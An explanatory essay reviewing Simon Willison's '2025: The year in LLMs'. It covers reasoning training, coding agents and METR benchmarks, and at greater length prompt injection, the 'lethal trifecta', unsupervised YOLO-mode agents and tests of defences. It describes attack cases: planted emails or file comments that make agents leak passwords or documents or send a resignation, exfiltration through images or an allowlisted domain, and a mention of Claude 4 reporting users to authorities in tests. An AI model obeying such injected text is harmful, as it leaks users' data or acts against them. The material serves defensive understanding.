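# Simon Willison's "2025: The year in LLMs": what it claimed and how the claims have held up

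## The review, its author and the ideas it relies on

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn from a very large amount of text how to continue a passage, which also enables them to answer questions and write code. On 31 December 2025 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison published *2025: The year in LLMs*, a survey of the field's year. It is the third and longest of his yearly reviews. His index page, *LLMs annual review*, lists the 2023 review at 2,974 words, the 2024 review at 7,490 and this one at 8,274.

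The review has 26 short sections, nearly all titled "The year of..." or "The year that...". Most of its argument concerns reasoning models (LLMs that work through intermediate steps before they answer), coding agents, and an attack called prompt injection. Seven sections are about models and their training: reasoning, the length of task a model can finish, gold-medal results in academic competitions, Chinese models, models that run on a laptop, image editing, and Willison's running joke of asking every new model to draw a pelican on a bicycle. Eight cover agents and coding, from the command line and test suites to the 110 small web tools that Willison built during the year, many of them on a phone. Four are about security, if one counts the section on Anthropic's Claude 4, a model that in some tests reported its users' wrongdoing to the authorities. Another four are about companies and prices.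 The last three cover culture and the environment: low-quality AI content or "slop", the unpopularity of data centres, and a list of favourite new words.

Willison reports that on 30 December 2025 Chinese models held the top five places among open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) in the ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. They scored between 64 and 68, and the best model from elsewhere, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, came sixth with 61. Meta's Llama 4 disappointed Willison mainly because both released versions were too large to fit on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory. He is openly unsure how much of a problem slop is, since he does not use Facebook and allows that it may be growing out of his sight. At least one trend that the review dates to 2025 had begun by 2024. The review presents the $200-a-month subscription as a precedent that emerged in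 2025, with Anthropic's top plan as the leading case, but Willison's 2024 review, *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, had already described OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro at that price.

Willison built tools for programmers before writing about LLMs. About two decades ago, Willison helped create Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites, while working at what Willison described to the analyst firm RedMonk as a tiny local newspaper in Kansas. Willison's *About me* page also lists Datasette, a tool for exploring and publishing data, and LLM, a command-line program for running language models. Willison has blogged since 2002 and, in a September 2022 post, gave prompt injection the name that is still used for it.

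The review discloses that Willison was using up a free allowance of Claude, which Anthropic had given in return for previewing a model, and planned to move to the $200 plan afterwards. It also discloses that in August 2025 Willison appeared in a launch video for GPT-5, filmed at OpenAI's headquarters. It does not mention that OpenAI paid for Willison's time, which is disclosed on the *About me* page. According to that page, this is the only payment Willison has accepted from an LLM vendor, though free credits and early access are frequent. Such favours could bias a judgement about which coding tool is pleasant to use, but they give no motive for the review's warnings against the vendors' browser products. If Willison has an interest there, it is in favour of warning readers, since someone known for naming a security problem has some stake in its remaining important.

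### How reasoning training works

The review traces reasoning models to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and attributes them to a training method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR).

An LLM generates text piece by piece, picking each piece according to probabilities, so eight attempts at 38 × 47 can produce eight different workings. A checking program compares each final answer with the known one and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If two attempts reach the correct answer, 1,786, and six don't, the average reward is 2/8, or 0.25. In a common version of the method, training scores each attempt against that average, so the two successes are 0.75 above it and the six failures are 0.25 below. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in the successful workings slightly more probable and the steps in the failed ones slightly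 less probable. If both successes split the problem into 38 × 40 and 38 × 7 and added the results, the model becomes slightly more likely to split its next multiplication the same way. The procedure repeats this over a great many problems.

Nobody has to write out worked solutions, because the useful steps come from the model's own attempts. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and there is nothing to adjust, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard for the model at that stage. Because the checker tests only the answer, a lucky guess earns as much as a sound derivation, and sound methods earn more only over many problems.

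The review relies on the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy to explain why this matters, using a passage that Willison had already quoted on 19 December 2025. Karpathy says that models trained in this way "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans", such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations and going back when something fails. He attributes most of the year's progress to longer runs of this training on models whose size stayed roughly the same. This is an informed insider's interpretation, and the review gives no figures to test it.

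The review also loosely treats "reasoning", "inference-scaling" and RLVR as three names for one thing. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines inference-time scaling as improving a model's performance by spending more computation while it generates an answer. Longer chains of reasoning are one way to do that. Another is sampling several answers to the same question, which needs no special training. RLVR is a training method that makes the extra computation unusually effective. Lambert notes that reasoning models also go through a large amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers supply the reward.

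The requirement that results be "verifiable" also limits where the method applies directly. A program can check a sum or test code, but it has no comparable way to check whether an essay is wise. It is therefore not very surprising that the review finds the largest gains in programming.

### From a reasoning model to an agent

Willison writes that the early demonstrations (logic puzzles and counting the letters in "strawberry") had little to do with their daily work. The combination of reasoning with tools changed their mind.

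An LLM on its own only produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a program. Willison's guide *How coding agents work* describes the harness, the software that does these things for the model. Suppose a web shop has a bug that makes a $100 order with a $10 discount come to $110. A programmer types a request for a fix. The harness sends the model this request along with standing instructions, which list the available tools and the format for calling them. The model outputs a line of text in that format to request a run of the shop's tests. The harness finds this line in the output, runs the tests on the computer, and adds the result, "expected 90, got 110", to the conversation.

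The model has no memory between calls, so the harness now sends the entire conversation again with the test result at the end. The model outputs some reasoning about where a total could go wrong, then a request to open the file that calculates prices. That file calls a function kept elsewhere. The next request opens that function, which has a plus sign where there should be a minus. The model then outputs a request to edit the function, which the harness carries out, followed by a request to run the tests again. The tests pass, and the model's final output is an ordinary reply with no tool request, so the loop stops.

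In the bug fix, each tool result gives the model new information partway through the problem. The training described above helps the model use it, because the model has learned to check intermediate steps and change course. A test result alters the model's parameters during training, but in the loop it changes only the text that the model has to continue.

Willison's definition of an agent closely fits this procedure. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), Willison wrote that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The definition includes a goal because the loop needs a stopping condition. Willison deliberately left out the user, since one LLM can set the goal for another. The review defines a coding agent as an agent that writes code, executes it, inspects the results and then iterates, and its main example is Anthropic's Claude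 Code.

Other people define "agent" differently. Willison once collected 211 definitions from Twitter users. OpenAI's press material in October 2025 described an agent as a system that can work independently on a user's behalf, which Willison found much too vague in a post on 6 October. In business the word often means a replacement for a member of staff, and Willison regards that kind of agent as science fiction because he thinks software cannot take responsibility for what it does. Agents plainly existed by the end of 2025 under the tools-in-a-loop definition, but Willison held that none existed under the staff-replacement one.

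### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

The loop is vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which text that an LLM reads while working contains instructions that the LLM then follows. Everything the harness adds to the conversation reaches the model as text, and some of that text comes from strangers. If an outsider planted a comment in the shop's pricing file with an instruction to send the machine's passwords to a certain web address, the model might follow it.

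The original case, described in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), was more innocent. Willison took it from examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. A program tells GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence is itself an instruction to ignore that request and output "Haha pwned!!" instead, which GPT-3 did. In a 2023 interview, reprinted in the blog series *Prompt injection* (2025), Willison said that they had named the flaw but not invented it. Within four days of Willison's post, the technology site Hackaday explained the idea under its new name in *What's Old Is New Again* (2022).

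The name "prompt injection" alludes to SQL injection, an old attack in which a careless program pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database executes part of that input as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by passing the command and the input separately. In 2022 Willison hoped for an equivalent fix for language models, but a note added by April 2023 called it extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current design. An LLM receives instructions and data as a single sequence of numbers, and any marker meant to separate the two is just more numbers in the sequence. Willison's 2024 review attributes prompt injection to "gullibility", the tendency of LLMs to believe what they are told.

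Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the safety restrictions built into the model itself, for instance by wrapping a request for a napalm recipe in a story about one's grandmother. Willison calls an attack prompt injection only if somebody's application has joined trusted instructions to untrusted text. In his view, a jailbreak usually results in an embarrassing screenshot, while the harm from a prompt injection depends on what the application can do. An email telling an assistant to forward the latest sales figures to an outside address could do real harm, yet it contains nothing that a filter trained on jailbreaks would recognise.

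Willison concedes that jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. Many chat products impose some of their safety rules by adding instructions to the conversation, and an attacker can use prompt injection against those. The security company Pillar Security, in *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, points out that two standard catalogues of attacks, from OWASP and MITRE, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. There is some basis for this, since both attacks work through crafted input. But Willison's narrower usage separates two problems with different victims, and the review's warnings about agents make sense only on that usage.

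### What the review offers as evidence

Much of the review rests on Willison's own experience. For example, he reports that a coding agent he directed entirely from an iPhone translated a JavaScript engine from C into Python, and that the result "mostly worked". This shows that an expert with a ready-made set of tests could do this in December 2025, but one success doesn't show how often such attempts fail. Nobody did the same job without the agent for comparison.

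Measurements by other people can fill part of that gap. The review reproduces the Artificial Analysis ranking and a chart by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showing the length of software tasks that successive models complete half the time. Testing many models on the same tasks can reveal a trend that no single user would see, but a chart can't show whether those tasks resemble the work people want done.

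A single working attack refutes the claim that a system is safe, while a long period without attacks proves very little. Willison applies this reasoning to their own habits in the review, admitting to running agents without approving each action, reporting no harm so far, and describing that lack of harm as the problem. The same reasoning underlies Willison's remark that a defence that stops 99% of attacks gets a failing grade, since an attacker can keep trying until one works. Still, a demonstration shows only that an attack is possible. We need a record of incidents to know how often criminals carry it out and how much it harms the victims.

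Willison also revisits his prediction from the start of 2025 that agents were not going to happen, and he judges it half right. A dated forecast is valuable because its author cannot quietly revise it once the outcome is known. However, the grade depends on what "agent" meant, and Willison settled on a definition only in September, about eight months after making the prediction.

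## Reasoning models and coding agents: daily use, benchmarks and a controlled trial

Willison's two main claims about the year in programming are that reasoning proved most useful for driving tools and that the most impactful event of 2025 was Anthropic's release of Claude Code in February. Anthropic announced Claude Code quietly, as the second item in a post about a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Willison reports that by 2 December the company credited it with revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, and all the major labs had released their own command-line coding agents.

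Willison supports the claim about tools with examples from his own work. Connecting a search engine to an LLM used to give questionable results, but by the end of 2025 GPT-5 Thinking could often answer even his more complex research questions. He also found that a good reasoning model with tools could diagnose even the worst bugs in a large codebase.

The review quotes Andrej Karpathy's explanation that RLVR turned out to deliver more capability per dollar than pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to continue text, so the labs gave it computing power they had meant for pretraining. Karpathy says the labs were working through an "overhang", meaning a stock of gains available at low cost because the method was new. Since that stock is finite, his account gives a reason to expect the gains to slow at some point.

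### What Willison built

Many of Willison's 110 small web tools are 100 to 200 lines long, so the collection probably totals 11,000 to 22,000 lines, much of which he admits is boilerplate. He does use the tools, and a counter in his browser had logged 824 visits to 97 pages. But Willison says that until November the code he wrote on his laptop was clearly more significant, because he reviewed it fully, tested it better and intended it for production.

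Two ports in December were more ambitious. JustHTML is a parser, a program that turns the text of a web page into a structured tree. Willison translated it from Python into JavaScript solely by prompting OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.2. That success led him to try the port of the JavaScript engine MicroQuickJS from his phone, with Claude Code. He would trust the result to run JavaScript he wrote himself, but not yet code from strangers.

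In both cases the agent could work against a conformance suite, an existing set of tests that any correct implementation must pass. A test for an HTML parser might contain markup with two tags closed in the wrong order and the exact tree a browser should build from it. The agent could use the suite to find its own errors, in conditions much like those of RLVR. Otherwise Willison would have had to find and describe each error himself, which is hardly practical on a phone. Ports also suit agents because most of the design decisions have already been made in the original program.

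Willison writes that he now deliberately looks for such test suites. This is sensible, but his projects are a poor sample because he picks jobs that suit the agents and has two decades of experience to draw on when he words a request or judges a result. We cannot infer from his successes how a less experienced programmer would fare, or how the agents would handle a customer's vague request with no test suite.

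### The Olympiad and METR's time horizons

In July 2025, reasoning models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Willison stresses that the models had no tools and that the problems are new each year, so none could have been in the training data. In September, models from both companies did similarly well at the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where they could run code but had no internet access. These contests are better controlled than Willison's own projects because other people chose the problems. But the Olympiad result is evidence of how well models reason without tools, and it has little bearing on whether reasoning is most useful for driving tools.

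METR's time horizons come closer to everyday programming. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, though someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

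Willison puts the length of tasks the best models could do at under 30 minutes in 2024 and nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. He also quotes METR's conclusion that this length doubles every seven months, but his figures imply faster growth. METR (2026) lists 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the tasks behind the chart in his review. Going from 30 minutes to 289 is a factor of 9.6, or about 3.3 doublings. Over the eleven months from the end of 2024 to the release of Opus 4.5, that is one doubling every 3.4 months, or about every four months if the best model of 2024 dated from October. At the seven-month rate, 30 minutes would have grown to only an hour and a half in those eleven months.

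A doubling time calculated from only two scores is subject to the error in both. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, which alone would put the doubling time anywhere between two and six months. Opus 4.5's score was also the record at the time, and a record is more likely than an ordinary score to be partly due to luck. Fitting a line through many models is safer, and here it gives nearly the same answer. METR found a doubling time of 109 days for models released since 2024. On an enlarged set of 228 tasks, introduced in January 2026, that figure fell to 89 days, while the figure for the whole period from 2019 remained at 196 days. The seven months that the review quotes is therefore a long-run average that understates the pace of 2025. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* had already mentioned a possible acceleration to a doubling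 every four months.

Time horizons kept growing in 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file, gives about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to separate the best models. It had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Ajeya Cotra of METR had guessed in January that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought this guess much too conservative, but declined to take the 12-hour figure literally.

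METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November 2026 and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. This is roughly what one would expect if, as Karpathy holds, most of the gains come from RLVR.

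Willison wrote that he was not convinced the seven-month pattern would continue, but did not say whether he expected faster or slower growth. If he expected growth to slow, that has not happened. The seven-month figure was a poor guide to the following months because the horizon grew faster than it predicted.

The meaning of a given increase in the horizon is less clear. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes barely differ in difficulty for an AI. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. The review reports almost exactly the harder rise for 2025. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, and neither does ErnestScribbler (2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon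 trend* allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons of individual models were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. METR's chart is therefore better evidence that models improved quickly than that any of them had a horizon of five hours.

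### A controlled trial of developers' speed

A model may complete long tasks in METR's tests without saving a working programmer any time. METR tested this in a randomised trial, published in July 2025, which the review does not discuss. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, mature projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real jobs and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, with even odds, whether AI could be used on each job. Fixing the jobs in advance matters because AI can inflate other measures of output, such as the number of lines written, without anybody getting more done. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code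 editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a time saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

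Willison (2025) discussed the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a short post named after the paper, and suggested that the tools have a steep learning curve. More than half of the participants had never used Cursor, and the one developer with over 50 hours of experience in it did get faster. Nate Rush, a co-author of the trial, replied that earlier studies had found gains among developers with no more experience than these. Rush also warned against settling on a single cause and listed at least five likely ones. Willison agreed but still picked one, that the developers already knew their code very well. The trial offers some support for this, since the slowdown was larger on the jobs that developers knew best. Willison's review of the year calls agents "extraordinarily useful" without mentioning the trial's result, which it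 should have included.

The trial casts doubt on first-hand reports of speed. A programmer who says that an agent saved an hour is guessing how long the work would have taken without it, and the developers in the trial misjudged the effect on their speed by 39 percentage points. The trial casts less doubt on reports of what an agent built. The MicroQuickJS port exists and mostly runs, whether or not it saved Willison any time. His small tools also differ from the jobs in the trial because he started them from scratch and probably would not have made many of them without a model.

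Later models may well have changed the result, but METR has had trouble measuring whether they did. It began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the figures the following February (METR, 2026). The ten developers who returned from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

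METR calls the new data unreliable because the developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away. The missing tasks are the ones on which AI was likely to help most, so METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than the estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, supports this view. It estimates the gain at 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted a substantial saving, so their forecasts seem to have been somewhat informative this time.

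### Reliability and November 2025

In a discussion of the review on the forum Hacker News, one programmer complained that the year had consisted of "getting reliable results from an unreliable process while assuming the process is reliable". Someone argued in reply that mistakes matter much less if a reasoning model can run its code, detect that it fails and fix it. When another commenter asked whether this happens reliably, the answer was that it does not happen every time, but often enough to be quicker than working alone.

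The argument about fixing mistakes holds when checks catch the mistakes. Suppose an agent gets a job right half the time, each attempt is independent, and a test catches every failure. Four attempts will then produce a correct result 94% of the time. In practice the attempts are not independent. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so trying again helps only with the remaining third. Tests also miss some mistakes, and METR reports that agents do substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole instead of by an automatic check. Whether using an agent is quicker than working alone is a judgement that the developers in the original trial got wrong.

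Anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it also needs a model that succeeds more than half the time. METR's 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, was only about 49 minutes for Opus 4.5. It rose to about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, according to Metavert, although the 50% horizon more than doubled.

Willison now says that agents became reliable enough for daily use in November 2025. In a September talk, *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had turned agents that often made mistakes into agents he could use from day to day. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, published on 24 November, Willison (2026) wrote that he had not been using Claude Code as a "daily driver" before November 2025, because he had to correct it so often that it did not clearly speed him up. That recollection fits the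 result of METR's original trial better than his enthusiasm in the review does.

It is also hard to reconcile with the review's emphasis on February. The review's report that Willison had used the web version of Claude Code almost daily since October is easier to explain, because he often sent it small jobs from his phone, and a programmer can use a tool every day without relying on it for the main work. Opus 4.5 also came out within weeks of the web version, so much of that daily use came after the change. The review does give the November date, but not in its section on Claude Code. Willison writes in the section on programming on a phone that Opus 4.5 had given him the confidence to attempt code for his serious projects, and he credits the frontier models of about November in the section on conformance suites. A reader who relied on the section on Claude Code could easily conclude that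 agents had been dependable since the spring.

There is still a case for dating the change to February. Anthropic's figure of $1 billion a year dates from eight days after the release of Opus 4.5, so most of the customers behind it must have signed up while Claude Code ran on earlier models. They found it worth paying for, though METR's trial gives reason not to assume that they worked faster. METR's estimates also don't show a clear break in November. On the original tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes and Opus 4.5 had one of 289, but the two intervals overlap widely. This is consistent with Willison's view that the November models were incremental improvements that took coding agents from not quite working to working. When an agent counts as working depends on the job and on how much correcting a programmer will tolerate, so other people may reasonably date the change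 earlier or later than he does.

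## Prompt injection and unsupervised agents: the warnings and the evidence

An agent that can fix a bug on its own can also do damage, and Willison's review gives two warnings about this. Attackers can use prompt injection to turn an agent against its user, and programmers are getting used to running agents without watching them.

### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Many people had wrongly guessed that "prompt injection" meant jailbreaking, so this time he deliberately chose a term they would have to look up.

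Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. Without private data, the agent has nothing worth stealing. If it never reads untrusted content, the attacker cannot get instructions to the model. If it cannot send information out, the model may still follow the attacker's instructions and collect the data, but the data never reaches the attacker.

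The argument depends on the premise that an LLM cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from other text it reads. Developers label each part of the conversation with its source and train models to follow the labels. But Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose research Willison discussed in June 2026, found that models rely more on a passage's style than on its label. Text that imitated a model's own reasoning got past the model's rules 61% of the time on average. When the researchers changed the style but kept the meaning, the figure fell to 10%. Training can make such attacks less likely to succeed, but an attacker can always look for a wording that the training did not cover.

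Suppose an assistant can read and send a user's email, and the user asks it to summarize the morning's unread messages. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction for the assistant to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. If the assistant follows the instruction, it leaks the documents, and the user may see only an ordinary summary.

The user could prevent this by giving the assistant a separate mailbox for public enquiries, with no tax documents in it, but then the assistant could not look up when a flight leaves or what the accountant wrote last year. Letting it read only mail from known contacts would keep the stranger's message out, unless a contact forwarded it, but dealing with mail from strangers is much of what people want an email assistant for. The user could also let the assistant read everything and draft replies, but not send them. This is the least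 inconvenient option, since the user only has to read each draft and press a button. Willison thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the three capabilities to remove.

Even so, it is easy to overlook a way for data to leak. Microsoft let its Copilot Cowork agent send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Willison reported in May 2026 that these messages could contain externally hosted images, and that loading the images could leak data to an attacker. Vendors can close such gaps in their own products, but they can do little when a user creates the trifecta by connecting one company's email tool to another company's web tool.

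Removing one of the three prevents data theft, but not every kind of harm. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asked an agent for an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. That attack needed no private data. An agent that can delete files could also delete them on a stranger's instructions, even if it had no way to send anything out.

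### YOLO mode and the Challenger analogy

By default, most coding agents ask the user to approve almost every action. In YOLO mode they act without asking, which Willison says makes them feel like a completely different product. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, a talk to Claude Code enthusiasts, Willison (2025) described asking the agent to get a newly released text-recognition model running on unfamiliar hardware. It took 40 minutes and three further prompts, and he had breakfast in the meantime. He told the audience that they should always use YOLO mode, and also that they should never use it, but they cheered only the first piece of advice.

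Willison (2025) explains this behaviour, including his own, with *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. The phrase "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had known for years about a fault in the O-rings, the seals in the booster rockets, but NASA stopped taking the risk seriously as launches kept succeeding. Rehberger argues, in a passage Willison quotes, that organisations using AI "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

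The statistics support Rehberger. Challenger broke up on the 25th shuttle flight. Even if one flight in ten were fatal, there would be an 8% chance of 24 flights without a disaster. Similarly, if one agent session in 10,000 ended in a serious theft, someone who had run 1,000 sessions would still have a 90% chance of having had no thefts, while 100,000 people running one session a day would suffer about ten thefts daily. Willison's record is good evidence that disasters are not common in his kind of use, but it can't show that they are rare enough to ignore.

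In some ways, uneventful use is even weaker evidence of safety for an agent than it was for the shuttle. Nobody was trying to make the O-rings fail, but an attacker chooses whom to target and when, so Willison's clean record may only mean that no one has tried. NASA could also inspect recovered boosters and find damaged seals, whereas the victim of a prompt injection may notice nothing. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which most scenarios required the attacker to keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's final reply. Participants still carried out 8,648 successful attacks.

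The analogy is less convincing about what the failure would look like. A shuttle accident kills the whole crew at once, while an agent usually puts one user's files or money at risk. Many small losses seem at least as likely as one large disaster, though a compromised tool that thousands of programmers install could still cause a large disaster.

People may also give up little safety when they stop approving actions. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent that, partway through, asked permission to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused, so the approval step that YOLO mode removes was evidently not protecting most of them.

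Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a second model check each action before it runs. It became the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans on 14 August. Anthropic says auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" all day, but points out that 11% would still get through.

### What a sandbox protects

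Willison's own answer is a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and network connections an agent can reach. He thinks the best ones run on somebody else's computer. In the review he recommends asynchronous coding agents, such as the web version of Claude Code, partly because they can run in YOLO mode by default without risking damage to the user's personal computer. Ordinary software enforces the restrictions, so they hold even when an attacker has fooled the model.

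A remote sandbox still exposes whatever the user puts into it, including source code and any passwords the agent needs for the job. If the agent can also browse the web freely, all three parts of the trifecta are present. Willison thinks access to files is easy to control but access to the network is really hard to control. Files can leak even when the agent is limited to a short list of approved sites. In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor showed that Claude Cowork, which had such a limit, would upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account, because Anthropic's own service was on the list. Most of Willison's code is already public, so he has less to lose than most programmers, and a company with proprietary code needs to be more careful than he does.

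A sandbox doesn't make the code an agent writes inside it safe to use elsewhere. In *Living Dangerously with Claude*, a Hacker News thread about the talk, matthewdgreen pointed out that programmers eventually publish the agent's code or run it with network access. If an attacker has hijacked the agent, that code may be malicious too. Another commenter called this tangential because the talk was about making YOLO mode safer. But it is a serious objection to relying on a sandbox alone, especially for people who let agents write code they never read.

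### AI-enabled browsers

A browser agent has the whole trifecta from the start because it works inside the user's logged-in accounts, reads pages written by anybody, and can submit forms. In the review Willison calls a prompt injection attack on such an agent "a terrifying prospect". He has still found these agents useful. In December 2025 he asked Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, to find a forgotten setting in his Cloudflare account, and it did so in under two minutes. He says he watched it "like a hawk". He is uneasy about people less paranoid than he is using these tools, and he is right to worry, since most users would not know what to watch for.

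OpenAI launched its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and listed the browser's protections (Fortune, 2025). They included systems to detect and block attack campaigns, a logged-out mode in which the agent works without the user's accounts, and a "Watch Mode" to keep users alert on sensitive sites. Logged-out mode cuts off the agent's access to much of the user's private data, in line with the trifecta argument. Watch Mode depends on users paying attention, and Anthropic's study of permission requests gives little reason to expect that they will.

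By December 2025 OpenAI had also built an automated attacker that searches for new prompt injections, and had trained the Atlas agent to resist the attacks it found. OpenAI still compared prompt injection to online scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. It advised users to stay logged out where possible, check confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad instructions such as telling the agent to deal with all their email.

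In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker, though injected text can still distort an answer. Willison welcomed the feature because its limits do not depend on an AI's judgement, but he inferred that ChatGPT's default settings offer no robust protection against a determined attacker. Stuckey said that Lockdown Mode was meant for people at elevated risk and made the product less useful.

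*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 20 July that four research teams had broken AI agents within ten days. The targets included Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome. A few days later, Boris Cherny of Anthropic described the new Claude Opus 5 as the company's model least vulnerable to prompt injection so far. Both companies have made attacks harder, but neither has a browser agent that is safe to leave unsupervised with access to a bank account.

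### Tests of the defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, attackers made some 272,000 attempts and succeeded against all 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

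If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 0.5% success rate has an even chance of at least one success after about 140 attempts. At 8.5%, it takes eight. Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound rather than an estimate of real-world danger, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

Attackers who know less do worse. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to try to extract a secret by email from an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. At the rate at which attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in the competition, about 30 would have worked. Willison took this as a sign that the labs' training is working, but he still would not build a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

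Anthropic's claims for auto mode are bolder. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 injection attempts against three Claude models running in auto mode, and all failed. Even if every attempt were independent, that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. Willison wanted more independent confirmation.

Later in August, Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. In some runs Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the clean-up. Willison later agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model had been tricked into running a malicious file and had not obeyed a hidden instruction. The attack harms the user either way, but the distinction matters when judging Trajectory Labs' result.

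According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers of the public competition repeated it several times up to August 2026, and several labs are now sponsoring a large bounty for prompt injections against agents in commercial use.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Most of the cases Willison collected in 2025 were demonstrations by security researchers, who usually told the vendor first. In EchoLeak, for example, an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data. Aim Labs reported it in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by June. In September 2025 Willison told The Economist that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars through prompt injection.

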